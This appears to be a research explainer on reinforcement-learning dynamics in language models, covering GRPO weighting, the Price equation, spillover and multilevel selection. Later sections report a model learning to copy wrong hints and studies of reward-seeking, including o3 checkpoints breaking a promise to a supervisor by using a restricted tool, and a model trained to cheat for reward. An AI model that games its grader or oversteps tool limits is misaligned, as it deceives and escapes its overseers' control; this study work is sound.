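Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show what the division does to the training objective. For right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, GRPO raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts instead of the average success rate $p$. The slope of this function is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\,2\arcsin\sqrt{p} \;=\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

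which is one divided by the standard deviation of the reward. A small gain in success rate has a weight of 2 on a prompt that the model solves half the time, 4.6 at a success rate of 5% or 95%, and 7.1 at 2%. In Bay and Yearick's set of mathematics problems, prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% account for 13.9% of the total weight on the updates without the division and 24.7% with it. That is the large-group limit. In a simplified simulation with groups of eight, Bay and Yearick found a smaller shift, from 14.3% to 17.0%.

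An update can raise this objective while lowering the average reward. This happens, for example, if the success rate falls from 0.50 to 0.46 on one prompt and rises from 0.02 to 0.05 on another.

| | Before | After | Change in success rate | Change in $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 0.50 | 0.46 | −0.04 | −0.080 |
| Second prompt | 0.02 | 0.05 | +0.03 | +0.167 |
| Both | | | −0.005 (mean) | +0.087 (sum) |

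The model now solves fewer problems on average, but GRPO's objective has improved. A fall in average reward during training therefore doesn't prove that the optimiser has failed.

The two objectives have the same optimum if the model can solve every prompt at once, and with only one prompt, raising either objective raises the other. They diverge when improving on one prompt makes the model worse on another, which can happen because the model uses the same weights for all prompts. Decugis and colleagues cite evidence that updates from prompts of different difficulty interfere in this way. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) makes a similar point about a version that rewards at least one success in several attempts. The arcsine objective has the same optimum as the original but may lead the model along a different path.

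Statisticians have long used the arcsine to make the sampling error of a proportion roughly the same at every level. This doesn't show that it is a good goal for training, and Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer it to the plain success rate.

### Groups with no signal

When responses are scored only as right or wrong, a group gives no reward signal if its responses are all right or all wrong. This happens with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the success rate and $G$ is the group size. In groups of eight, the probability is below 1% at a success rate of 50%, but about 85% at a success rate of 2%.

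Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong are common in practice. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, trained models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with groups of eight and recorded how often a group contained both right and wrong answers. The shares for the smaller and larger models were 45.8% and 53.4% on mathematics problems, and 37.2% and 42.8% on logic puzzles. The remaining groups gave no reward signal, and they made up more than half of the total in three of the four runs and 46.6% in the other.

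Larger groups reduce the share of unanimous groups only up to a point. Bay and Yearick calculate that 17% of groups would still be unanimous at a group size of 64, mostly because the model had solved 11% of the problems either every time or never in 64 recorded attempts. Training also creates more unanimous groups as the model masters prompts. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 81.2% of prompts a model solved on every attempt in one pass through the data were still fully solved in the next.

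Unanimous groups still affect a pooled correlation. Suppose a log contains one group of eight correct responses, six of which open with praise, and one group of eight wrong responses, two of which do. The correlation between praise and reward across the log is +0.5, all of it due to the difference between the two prompts, but neither group contributes any reward signal to the update.

Some trainers avoid wasting updates on these groups. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and draws replacements, a method called dynamic sampling. Discarding groups also changes which prompts appear in logged averages. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, DAPO generated three times as many responses per step as GRPO, and each step took 453 seconds, compared with 248 for GRPO.

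How the trainer replaces discarded groups can affect the direction of the update. If it draws new prompts at random, the average update becomes larger but each prompt's relative influence stays the same, because the discarded groups would have contributed nothing. If it instead resamples answers to the same prompt until they disagree, as Ellison and colleagues describe (with a cap on attempts), difficult prompts gain influence. With groups of eight and no cap, the influence of a prompt with a 2% success rate grows 6.7-fold, while that of a prompt with a 50% success rate barely changes. For prompts A and B above, resampling would change the average from about +0.002 to −0.038, reversing its sign even without division by the standard deviation.

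### Filtering responses by reward

Developers also use reward to select training data. They sample responses, keep the better ones and fine-tune a model to imitate them. If they do this in the easy/hard example and keep each response with a probability equal to its reward, the trait appears in 66% of the kept responses, up from 50% in the original sample.

This increase comes from the pooled covariance. When developers keep responses in proportion to reward, the trait rate in the data changes by the pooled covariance divided by the average reward, here 0.08/0.5 = 0.16. The between-prompt part of the covariance matters because filtering, unlike a policy update, changes how many examples come from each prompt. Here, filtering raises the easy prompt's share of the responses from 50% to 82%.

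A model that fits the kept data prompt by prompt nevertheless shows the trait less often:

| | Trait rate before | Trait rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | 80% | 78% |
| Hard prompt | 20% | 11% |
| Both prompts, equally common | 50% | 45% |

On the easy prompt, filtering keeps 0.82 of the original responses, including 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with the trait, so 78% of the kept responses have it. On the hard prompt, filtering keeps 0.18, including 0.02 with the trait, or 11%. The model's trait rate falls on both prompts, although an auditor might expect an increase from seeing the rate in the training data as a whole rise from 50% to 66%.

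The extra examples from the easy prompt still affect how much weight fine-tuning gives each prompt. Developers can prevent this by averaging over the kept responses to each prompt before averaging over prompts. Davis and Recht show that, for right-or-wrong rewards, this is approximately equivalent to raising the average of $\log p$, and exactly equivalent if the trainer samples each prompt until it has a fixed number of correct responses. A small gain in $p$ then has a weight of $1/p$, which favours hard prompts even more strongly than GRPO does. Unlike GRPO, this method gives no extra weight to prompts that the model almost always solves.

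The between-prompt part can influence behaviour if developers use the filtered data to train a different model that can't tell the prompts apart. A model with only one trait rate for both prompts would learn a rate of 50% from the original responses but 66% from the filtered ones, even though the trait lowered the reward on both prompts.

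## From reward correlation to a change in behaviour

A covariance between trait and reward describes responses the model has already produced, but an auditor usually wants to know how much more or less often the model will show the trait after the update. The Price equation gives that change. George Price published it in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes gene frequencies, and Soubki and colleagues rederive it for language models by treating each prompt-response pair as a member of a population.

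They use the equation to study *trait hitchhiking*, a rise or fall in a trait that the reward doesn't target. It happens when training makes higher-reward responses more likely and those responses also tend to have the trait, or to lack it. They compare this with the foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. Belyaev selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

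### The Price equation for one update

Take a fixed set of prompts with fixed weights. For each response, let $\omega$ be its probability after the update divided by its probability before:

$$\omega(x,y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

A ratio of 1.1 means that the update made the response 10% more likely. To get an average under the new policy, we can take responses from the old policy and weight each one by its ratio. If $s$ is a response's trait level before the update and $s+\Delta s$ is its level afterwards, the trait rate $T$ changes by

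$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega\,(s+\Delta s)]-\mathbb{E}[s],$$

where both averages use the old policy. The ratio averages 1 because the new probabilities add up to 1, so $\mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[s]$ is the covariance of $\omega$ and $s$. The result is the Price equation:

$$\Delta T=\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)}_{\text{selection}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

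The selection term measures whether the update raised the probability of responses with more of the trait. The transmission term measures how much the update changed the trait level of a given response. For a trait we measure in the text, transmission is zero, since a flattering sentence is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. Transmission matters for traits we measure from the model's internal activity, because an update can change how the model represents the same text.

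*PRICE-RL*, which presents an algorithm for designing biological sequences, uses the terms "selection" and "transmission" differently. There, selection reweights variants that the policy already supports, and transmission moves the policy into new regions of sequence space.

### The ratio averages 1 on every prompt

The ratio averages 1 on each prompt separately, as well as over the whole set:

$$\mathbb{E}[\omega\mid x]=\sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_y\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=1$$

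We can now apply the law of total covariance to $\omega$ and $s$. The between-prompt part is the covariance of $\mathbb{E}[\omega\mid x]$ with each prompt's trait rate. It is zero because $\mathbb{E}[\omega\mid x]$ is the same on every prompt. This leaves

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s\mid x)\big].$$

The selection term is therefore entirely within-prompt. An update can change the relative likelihood of responses to an easy prompt, but it can't make the prompt more common.

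Suppose that an update lowers the log-odds of the trait by 0.2 on both prompts in the easy/hard example.

| | Ratio for responses with the trait | Ratio for responses without it | Trait rate before | Trait rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | 0.958 | 1.170 | 80% | 76.6% |
| Hard prompt | 0.850 | 1.038 | 20% | 17.0% |

The covariance between the probability ratio and the trait is −0.034 on the easy prompt and −0.030 on the hard one. The average is −0.032, which matches the fall in the overall trait rate from 50% to 46.8%, and pooling the responses gives the same value. The pooled covariance between reward and the trait, however, is +0.08. An auditor can ignore prompt labels when correlating a trait with the probability ratio, but not when correlating it with reward.

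This result holds only if the prompt weights stay fixed. Filtering responses by reward raised the easy prompt's share of the data from 50% to 82%, so the average ratio was 1.64 on the easy prompt and 0.36 on the hard prompt. This shift introduced the between-prompt part into the filtered data. In a small sample, the average ratio on a prompt will also differ from 1 by chance, which adds noise to estimates of the selection term.

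### Spillover between prompts

The Price equation contains the probability ratio but not the reward. To predict behaviour from reward, we also need to know how reward changes the ratio.

The simplest case is an idealised update that multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta A}$, where $A$ is its advantage and $\eta$ is a small step size, and then rescales each prompt's probabilities to sum to 1. The ratio of new to old probability is then about $1+\eta A$. If the advantage is reward minus the prompt's average reward, the trait rate changes by about $\eta$ times the average within-prompt covariance of trait and reward.

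A model that stored separate probabilities for every prompt could work this way. Soubki and colleagues simulate a similar model, with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. The reward depends on a hidden quality score. The trait has no effect on reward but is correlated with quality, and it becomes more common when that correlation is positive and less common when it is negative. In this simulation, an update on one prompt doesn't affect any other prompt.

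The simulation doesn't test whether the within-prompt or the pooled correlation determines the outcome. Soubki and colleagues draw the quality and trait of each response independently of the other responses to the same prompt, so on average only about one sixteenth of the initial covariance lies between prompts, with the same sign as the rest.

A real language model uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one prompt can change its behaviour on others. This effect is *spillover*. For a small step that raises average reward, the change in the trait rate on prompt $x$ is approximately

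$$\Delta T(x)\;\approx\;\eta\sum_{x'} w(x')\;\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[s\mid x]\cdot\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[R\mid x'],$$

where $w(x')$ is the weight of prompt $x'$ in training. The first gradient is the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to raise the trait rate on $x$. The second is the direction that raises reward on $x'$. If the two directions are similar, training on $x'$ makes the trait more common on $x$. If they are at right angles, it has no effect.

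The formula depends on how reward on $x'$ changes with the policy, not on how high it is. A high average reward on one prompt therefore can't promote the traits that happen to be common there. Rewards on other prompts can affect behaviour on $x$ only through spillover. (Standard GRPO also rescales each prompt's contribution when it divides by the standard deviation.)

Because of spillover, a trait can become more common on a prompt where it lowers reward. Even without spillover, a trait's rate can rise when its within-prompt covariance with reward is negative, or fall when it is positive. When a model has a separate adjustable score for each response, a plain gradient step changes that score in proportion to the response's advantage multiplied by its current probability. For the same advantage, the scores of common responses therefore change more. Suppose a trait appears in one common response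 with slightly above-average reward and in many rare responses with low reward. The trait rate can then rise even though the within-prompt covariance is negative.

The average within-prompt covariance is therefore a better guide to training than the pooled covariance, but it isn't a guarantee.

### Learning to follow wrong hints

The arithmetic experiment with hints, in which only correct answers earn a reward, shows how strong spillover can be. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on questions with four options each. The hints were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the version, and a control version had no hints. They ran each version three times with different random seeds, for 100 updates per run.

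They measured sycophancy by giving the model each of the 512 test questions twice, with a hint suggesting a different wrong option each time. The score is how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested the other one. It is 0 if changing the hint has no effect and 1 if the model always copies the hint.

By the end of training, the model followed almost every wrong hint in one of three runs when hints were right half the time, and in two of three runs each when hints were right 75% or 90% of the time. The score ended near zero with less reliable hints and in the control. The control model learned the arithmetic and answered 99% of the test questions correctly without hints.

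We can work out why hint reliability matters by treating "chooses the hinted option" as the trait. Suppose the model initially ignores the hint, has accuracy $a$, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options.

If the hint is right, choosing the hinted option and answering correctly are the same event, so the covariance of trait and reward is $a(1-a)$. If the hint is wrong, the model chooses the hinted option with probability $(1-a)/3$ and never earns a reward for it, so the covariance is $-a(1-a)/3$. When a share $p$ of the hints are right, the average within-prompt covariance is

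$$p\,a(1-a)-(1-p)\,\frac{a(1-a)}{3}=\frac{a(1-a)(4p-1)}{3}.$$

This is positive whenever hints are right more than 25% of the time, whatever the model's accuracy. The table uses 25% accuracy, which a model would get by guessing.

| Hints that are right in training | Average covariance for a guessing model | Runs that end up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.038 | 0 of 3 |
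| 25% | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | +0.063 | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | +0.125 | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | +0.163 | 2 of 3 |

The results fit the calculation, though three runs per version are too few to locate a threshold. The trait correlates with higher reward on questions with right hints and lower reward on questions with wrong ones. The model can distinguish the two kinds of question only by doing the arithmetic. If it doesn't, it can only learn one habit for both, and whether that habit raises reward depends on the average over the training questions.

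All the hints in the test were wrong, so copying them would have earned no reward on any test question. The model copied them anyway, because training on questions with right hints had taught it to copy wrong ones too. An auditor who calculated the within-prompt covariance on the test questions would have wrongly predicted that training would reduce copying. The auditor would need to calculate it on the training questions, in the proportions used in training.

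The calculation doesn't explain why runs with the same hints ended differently. A model that learns arithmetic also chooses the hinted option more often when the hint is right, so positive covariance can strengthen either arithmetic or copying. The factor $a(1-a)$ shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. Training would therefore push less strongly toward copying in a run that happened to learn the arithmetic early, which may be why some runs avoided the habit.

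Once the model always copies the hint, the reward no longer changes its behaviour. All eight responses are right when the hint is right and wrong when it is wrong, so every advantage is zero. If the model occasionally guesses among the other options instead, those guesses are always wrong when the hint is right and correct only a third of the time when it is wrong. On average, training then discourages such guesses as long as hints are right more than a quarter of the time.

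The selection term closely matched the measured change in hint-following. In every version, the estimate and the direct measurement, each averaged over the three runs, differed by less than 0.016 at the end of training.

Soubki and colleagues suggest countering an unwanted trait by subtracting a penalty $\lambda s$ from the reward, which lowers the within-prompt covariance by $\lambda$ times the trait's variance. If the penalty applied to every answer that matched the hint, $\lambda$ would have to exceed $(4p-1)/3$ to make the average covariance negative for a guessing model. When hints are right 90% of the time ($p = 0.9$), this threshold is 0.87, and a penalty that large would cancel most of the reward for a correct answer whenever the hint was right. A more precise penalty would have to target the effect of changing the hint, as the test does, which would require responses to the same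 question with different hints.

### Features inside the model

Soubki and colleagues also tested the equation on traits inside a model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, to read activity in the middle of Qwen3.5-2B-Base. Each feature was treated as a trait, and its level in a response was its highest activation at any point in that response. They tracked 15 of the 32,768 features: the five with the most positive correlation with correct answers before training, the five with the most negative, and five controls with correlations near zero.

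The model then trained on school mathematics problems for 20 updates, in three runs. Only the layers after the autoencoder's reading point could change, so a given response always had the same feature activations and the transmission term was zero. For the ten features that correlated with reward, the predicted and measured changes in each update had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02. Features generally rose or fell in line with the sign of their initial correlation with reward. Most of the change in the features came in the first three to five updates, although accuracy on the training problems kept improving, from about 16% to 63%.

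To choose the features, Soubki and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 150 questions and calculated a single pooled correlation across all the responses (up to 1,200). A feature that is active whenever a question involves small numbers could rank highly because such questions are easier, even if it had the same value in every response to a given question. Selection couldn't change the average level of such a feature.

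The positive and negative features mostly moved in the direction of their pooled correlation, so they must have varied among responses to the same question. This suggests that the within-prompt and pooled correlations usually had the same sign for these features. The experiment doesn't show which correlation would have predicted the change better if the two had disagreed.

The choice of controls has a similar problem, because a pooled correlation near zero can result from within-prompt and between-prompt parts that cancel, as in Simpson's medical table. In a version of the experiment where all layers could change, Soubki and colleagues used fresh samples to measure the selection term over the first three updates. In the first run, the term was negative for all five controls, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero. One control fell by 0.14 through selection, while two features from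 the positive group rose by only about 0.10.

Hidden within-prompt correlations could explain these shifts, but so could spillover or a general change in how the model writes its answers. A better ranking would use the same responses but subtract each question's average from both the feature activation and the correctness score before calculating the correlation.

The version with all layers also shows why transmission matters. For the five features with positive initial correlations, the average size of the transmission term was 55% of the average size of the measured change. For the five with negative correlations, it was only 2%. One feature's average activation fell by about 0.05 over the first three updates of the first run, because transmission lowered it by about 0.14 while selection raised it by about 0.10. The signs were the same in the other two runs. An auditor who tracked only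 the average activation would have missed that training was favouring responses with more of this feature.

### Accounting and forecasting

The Price equation is an identity that holds whatever happens in training, so the close match between predicted and measured changes is less impressive than it looks. The experiments do show that a few hundred sampled responses per update can be enough to estimate the equation's terms. In the simulation with 512 prompts, samples of 64 or more kept the final error to about 0.005.

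We need the updated model to calculate the probability ratio, and by then we could measure the trait directly. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a mechanism for accounting, not for forecasting training. It can attribute a change to selection or transmission after the fact, but a forecast also needs a rule for how rewards will change the policy and how the correlations will change with it. The hint experiment shows why a single measurement isn't enough, since the correlation vanishes both when a model masters the arithmetic and when it copies every hint.

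Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research want to replace the mostly qualitative arguments about how traits spread with measurements, and they tested the framework on several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. One of its predictions is that, for a given amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, where an environment is a type of task with its own prompts and way of scoring responses.

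A small calculation shows how spillover could produce this effect. Suppose a trainer divides a fixed number of updates equally among $N$ environments. Each update strengthens a local skill by one unit in the environment where it is applied and has no effect elsewhere. It strengthens a general strategy by one unit in that environment and by 0.05 units in each of the others. In any one environment, the local skill then improves by $1/N$ as much as it would if all the updates had gone there, while the general strategy improves by $(1+0.05(N-1))/N$ as much.

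| Environments | Local skill | General strategy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.145 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.060 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.051 | 51 |

The general strategy and the local skill both improve more slowly in each environment as training becomes more varied, but the local skill slows much more. Even weak spillover becomes decisive when there are enough environments. The calculation assumes that the general strategy is equally useful everywhere and that spillover is equally strong between any two environments. Spillover would probably be weaker between very different environments.

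### When reward-seeking could spread

A reward-seeking model thinks about what its grader wants and acts on that instead of on what its users or developers intend. This strategy could work in many environments. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, explores when it would come to dominate training. The post's toy model sorts responses into those that use reward-seeking reasoning and those that don't. Each approach has its own skill level in each environment. Skill improves with use and can transfer to other environments.

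With a single environment, reward-seeking can win out over the direct approach in two ways. It may start with a higher average reward, with the direct approach improving too slowly to catch up. Or the two may start with the same average reward, with reward-seeking improving faster. The initial difference in reward is a comparison within one environment, like GRPO's comparison of responses to one prompt.

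More environments increase the total effect of transfer, so reward-seeking in the toy model can start out very rare and still dominate after training with enough environments. The number of environments needed, plotted against the initial rate of reward-seeking on logarithmic scales, follows a roughly straight line. Simulations with environments of varying similarity gave the same result, as long as reward-seeking improved reward on average and transferred no worse than direct skills. Training in this model continues until the outcome settles, whereas the prediction from Trait Selection Decomposition is for a fixed amount of compute.

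*Physics of RL* presents these results as hypotheses and describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including the assumption that improving at a task directly doesn't help a reward-seeking model with the same task. It reports no experiments with language models. Two comments below the post raise further problems. One is that arithmetic also works across many environments, so generality alone doesn't distinguish reward-seeking from ordinary competence. The other is that reward-seeking should lose out if it only adds extra reasoning to a local skill that the model needs anyway.

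### Measurements on o3 and Olmo 3

Testing whether a model is reward-seeking is hard because the grader usually rewards what the developer wants. When it does, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one give the same responses. If they earn the same reward on a prompt, the within-prompt covariance between reward-seeking and reward is zero, and training on that prompt does not directly favour either.

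Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, get around this by changing what a model believes about its grader. They write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, and train two copies of the model on them. One copy learns that the grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer another, while the other copy learns the reverse. If each copy tends to write code the way it believes the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preferences above those of users. Other versions of the experiment replace users with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law.

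They tested checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader generally increased as reinforcement learning continued. Preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become better at following anything they learned from the documents.

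The most worrying result comes from a test in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't complete its task without it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had taught it that the grader rewards completing the task, and 9% if they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two rates grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. This gap is more informative than the individual rates, because both sets of documents discuss honesty and may have made the models more honest in general.

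To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), reports a much smaller change for a version of Kimi K2.5 that Redwood had trained similarly. Redwood judged that this model had absorbed the cheating less deeply.

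These results are good evidence that reward-seeking increased during this o3 run, at least on the tasks tested, but they don't show why. Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to increase reward-seeking because tracking the grader's preferences scores well in many environments. To test this explanation, we would need to know whether reward-seeking responses received higher rewards than other responses to the same prompts, and how much training in one environment increased reward-seeking in others.

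We also don't know how common the effect is. *A Science of Scheming*, a summary page of Apollo Research's work, describes the paper as finding that production reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking. The paper's own claim is narrower, reporting an increase on some coding and alignment tasks in one series of checkpoints. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the finding with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not see the effect. Olmo 3 is a different model with different training, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it counts against assuming that all reinforcement learning of this kind produces reward-seeking.

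## What multilevel selection adds and where the comparison fails

A trait that puts its bearers at a disadvantage in every group can still spread through the whole population if groups with more of the trait grow faster. *Multilevel selection*, a theory from evolutionary biology, treats competition within groups and competition among groups as separate processes. The same mathematics applies to training, with each prompt as a group and the responses as its members, but an ordinary policy update lacks the mechanism that spreads such traits in nature.

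### Price's two-level equation

In 1972 George Price extended his equation to populations divided into groups. Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, gives the part that describes selection, leaving transmission aside. In notation close to his, it is

$$\Delta\bar z=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_j\big[\mathrm{Cov}(w,z\mid j)\big]}_{\text{within groups}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_j(W_j,Z_j)}_{\text{between groups}}$$

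Here $z$ is a member's trait level and $w$ is its relative fitness, meaning its number of offspring divided by the population average. $Z_j$ and $W_j$ are the averages of $z$ and $w$ in group $j$. Larger groups get more weight.

This is the law of total covariance again, with relative fitness in place of reward. Price and several later biologists read the first term as individual selection and the second as group selection. As Okasha points out, the equation holds even if the groups are arbitrary, so we can group responses by prompt.

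### How altruists can lose in every group and gain overall

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson gave a standard example in *Unto Others* (1998). Gildenhuys (2003), in *The Evolution of Altruism*, reprints the example's numbers and disputes what they mean.

Each organism would have 10 offspring if there were no altruists. An altruist gives up 1 of its own offspring and enables the 99 other members of its group to have 5 more in total, shared equally. In a group with 20 altruists, each altruist receives help from the other 19, so it has 10 − 1 + 5 × 19/99 = 9.96 offspring. A non-altruist receives help from all 20 and gives up none, so it has 11.01.

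| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members before | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Altruists before | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Offspring per altruist | 9.96 | 12.99 | 12.38 |
| Offspring per non-altruist | 11.01 | 14.04 | 11.62 |
| Members after | 1,080 | 1,320 | 2,400 |
| Altruists after | 18.4% | 78.7% | 51.6% |

Altruists have about one fewer offspring than non-altruists in each of the two groups, so their share falls in both. Their share of the whole population rises because the group with more altruists grows more. In Price's equation, the within-group term is −0.014 and the between-group term is +0.030, which add up to the overall increase of 0.016.

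Altruism increases only because the groups grow by different amounts. If each group contributed the same number of organisms to the next generation, altruists would make up 48.6% of it (the average of 18.4% and 78.7%), and altruism would decline.

Gildenhuys objects that Sober and Wilson never use a value for "group fitness" in their calculation. The offspring numbers for altruists and non-altruists in each group are enough to produce the result. Altruists gain a net total of 238 units of fitness and non-altruists gain 162, because most of the help goes to other altruists.

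He also rejects Sober and Wilson's comparison with the Berkeley admissions figures. In their simplified version, being a man has no effect on admission, and men apply more often to the easier department. Altruism does affect reproduction, because it makes the second group grow. The altruism numbers still meet the statistical definition of a Simpson's reversal, so his objection concerns only what causes the reversal. The objection matters for training because the easy/hard example is more like Berkeley. The trait is common on the easy prompt but doesn't make the prompt easy.

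### The effect in bacteria

Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, produced the effect with two engineered strains of *E. coli*. One strain, the producers, makes a molecule that passes through cell membranes and switches on resistance to an antibiotic. The other strain, the nonproducers, responds to the molecule but doesn't make it, so its cells get the protection without the metabolic burden of production.

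In each of 21 trials, the researchers mixed the strains in 12 proportions, from no producers to only producers. They grew the cultures without the antibiotic, diluted them a hundredfold into a medium containing it and measured them after 12 to 13 hours. Nonproducers grew faster than producers in every mixture, but cultures that started with more producers grew larger. The correlation between the initial share of producers and the final size was 0.988.

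For 19 of the trials, the researchers then pooled equal volumes of the ten cultures that had contained both strains. The producers' overall share had risen by an average of 10.5 percentage points, although their share had not risen in any individual culture.

The reversal disappears if the cultures keep growing until they run out of room, because a culture that started with 20% producers then ends up about as large as one that started with 80%.

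It also requires groups with very different compositions. To create them repeatedly, Chuang and colleagues diluted a mixture so heavily that 288 wells started with an average of two or three cells each. By chance, some wells received mostly producers and others mostly nonproducers. After each round of growth, they pooled the wells and diluted the mixture again. Producers rose from 10% of the population to over 95% in five rounds.

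### Training as soft selection

In the training version of Price's equation, the members are responses, the groups are prompts, and relative fitness is the probability ratio $\omega$. A prompt's group fitness is the average of $\omega$ over its responses. This average is 1 for every prompt, so the between-group term is zero.

A GRPO batch has a similar structure, since each prompt has the same number of responses and the advantages add up to zero. However, the average ratio would be 1 even if the trainer used raw rewards.

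Biologists call the matching case *soft selection*. Each group contributes a fixed share to the next generation, for instance because food is limited, and its members compete with one another for that share. The calculation in which altruism declined to 48.6% was an example. Under soft selection, faster group growth can't compensate for a trait that lowers its bearers' success within every group, because no group grows faster than another.

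### The dispute over group selection

Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether soft selection involves any group selection. According to Price's equation it involves none, but according to *contextual analysis*, a regression method that Heisler and Damuth brought from the social sciences into biology in 1987, it usually involves some.

In Price's method, the between-group term can be positive even when selection acts only on individuals. Heisler and Damuth wanted to correct this weakness, which Sober had illustrated with an example about height. Suppose taller organisms have more offspring and the group an organism lives in makes no difference. Groups with many tall members will have higher average fitness, so the between-group term is positive, but the difference between groups is a by-product of selection on individuals.

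Contextual analysis therefore tests whether the group's average trait helps to predict a member's fitness once we know the member's own trait. It fits the regression

$$w=\alpha+\beta_1 z+\beta_2 Z_j+e$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant and $e$ is the error. The method then attributes $\beta_1\mathrm{Var}(z)$ of the change to individual selection and $\beta_2\mathrm{Var}(Z_j)$ to group selection.

Two slopes show how this differs from Price's method. Let $a$ be the within-group slope of fitness against the trait, which is the average within-group covariance of the two divided by the trait's average within-group variance. Let $b$ be the slope of the groups' average fitness against their average trait. Fitting the regression gives $\beta_1=a$ and $\beta_2=b-a$.

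| | Price's equation | Contextual analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Individual selection | $a$ × variance within groups | $a$ × total variance |
| Group selection | $b$ × variance between groups | $(b-a)$ × variance between groups |

Both columns add up to the same total. If the groups differ in their average trait, Price's equation shows group selection whenever $b$ isn't zero, while contextual analysis shows it whenever $b$ differs from $a$. In the height example, $a$ and $b$ are equal, so contextual analysis shows no group selection. Under soft selection, $b$ is zero, so Price's equation shows none, but contextual analysis does unless $a$ is also zero.

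Okasha illustrates soft selection with fifty organisms in five groups of ten. Each group leaves 20 offspring, but large organisms produce more than their share of them. Small organisms start as half of the population, with their share of each group ranging from 10% to 90%. In the next generation, they make up 29% of the population.

The table compares his example with the altruists and with two uses of reward in the easy/hard example. One is the policy update that lowered the trait's log-odds by 0.2 on both prompts. The other is filtering, in which developers keep responses in proportion to reward, so reward divided by its average replaces relative fitness.

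| | Total change | Price: within | Price: between | Contextual: individual | Contextual: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists | +0.016 | −0.014 | +0.030 | −0.022 | +0.038 |
| Okasha's small organisms | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0 | −0.35 | +0.14 |
| Policy update | −0.032 | −0.032 | 0 | −0.050 | +0.018 |
| Filtering by reward | +0.160 | −0.032 | +0.192 | −0.050 | +0.210 |

The policy update and the filtering have the same within-group term, −0.032. They differ only in the between-group term, which is zero for the update and large for the filtering. Filtering therefore resembles the altruism example, while the policy update resembles Okasha's small organisms.

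In the contextual analysis of the policy update, the group component of +0.018 reflects the competition that a response faces on its prompt. The update multiplies the probability of a response without the trait by 1.170 on the easy prompt but only by 1.038 on the hard one, because 80% of responses on the easy prompt have the trait and lose probability, and the few without it share the gain. Responses with the trait also do better on the easy prompt, where their probability is multiplied by 0.958 rather than the hard prompt's 0.850, because most of their competitors have the same disadvantage.

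The +0.018 would be the same if the easy prompt had the lower average reward instead of the higher one, as long as the trait rates and the shift in log-odds stayed the same. An auditor who called it "group selection for the trait" might wrongly suggest that training reinforces whatever is common on high-reward prompts.

Okasha argued in 2004 that each answer had some merit, but he preferred contextual analysis because it separates the effects of two correlated traits, the individual's and the group's. The main objection relies on a principle associated with the biologist Richard Lewontin, that selection at any level requires fitness differences at that level. Okasha replied that this is clearly true only if a group's fitness means the number of new groups it produces, not its members' average number of offspring.

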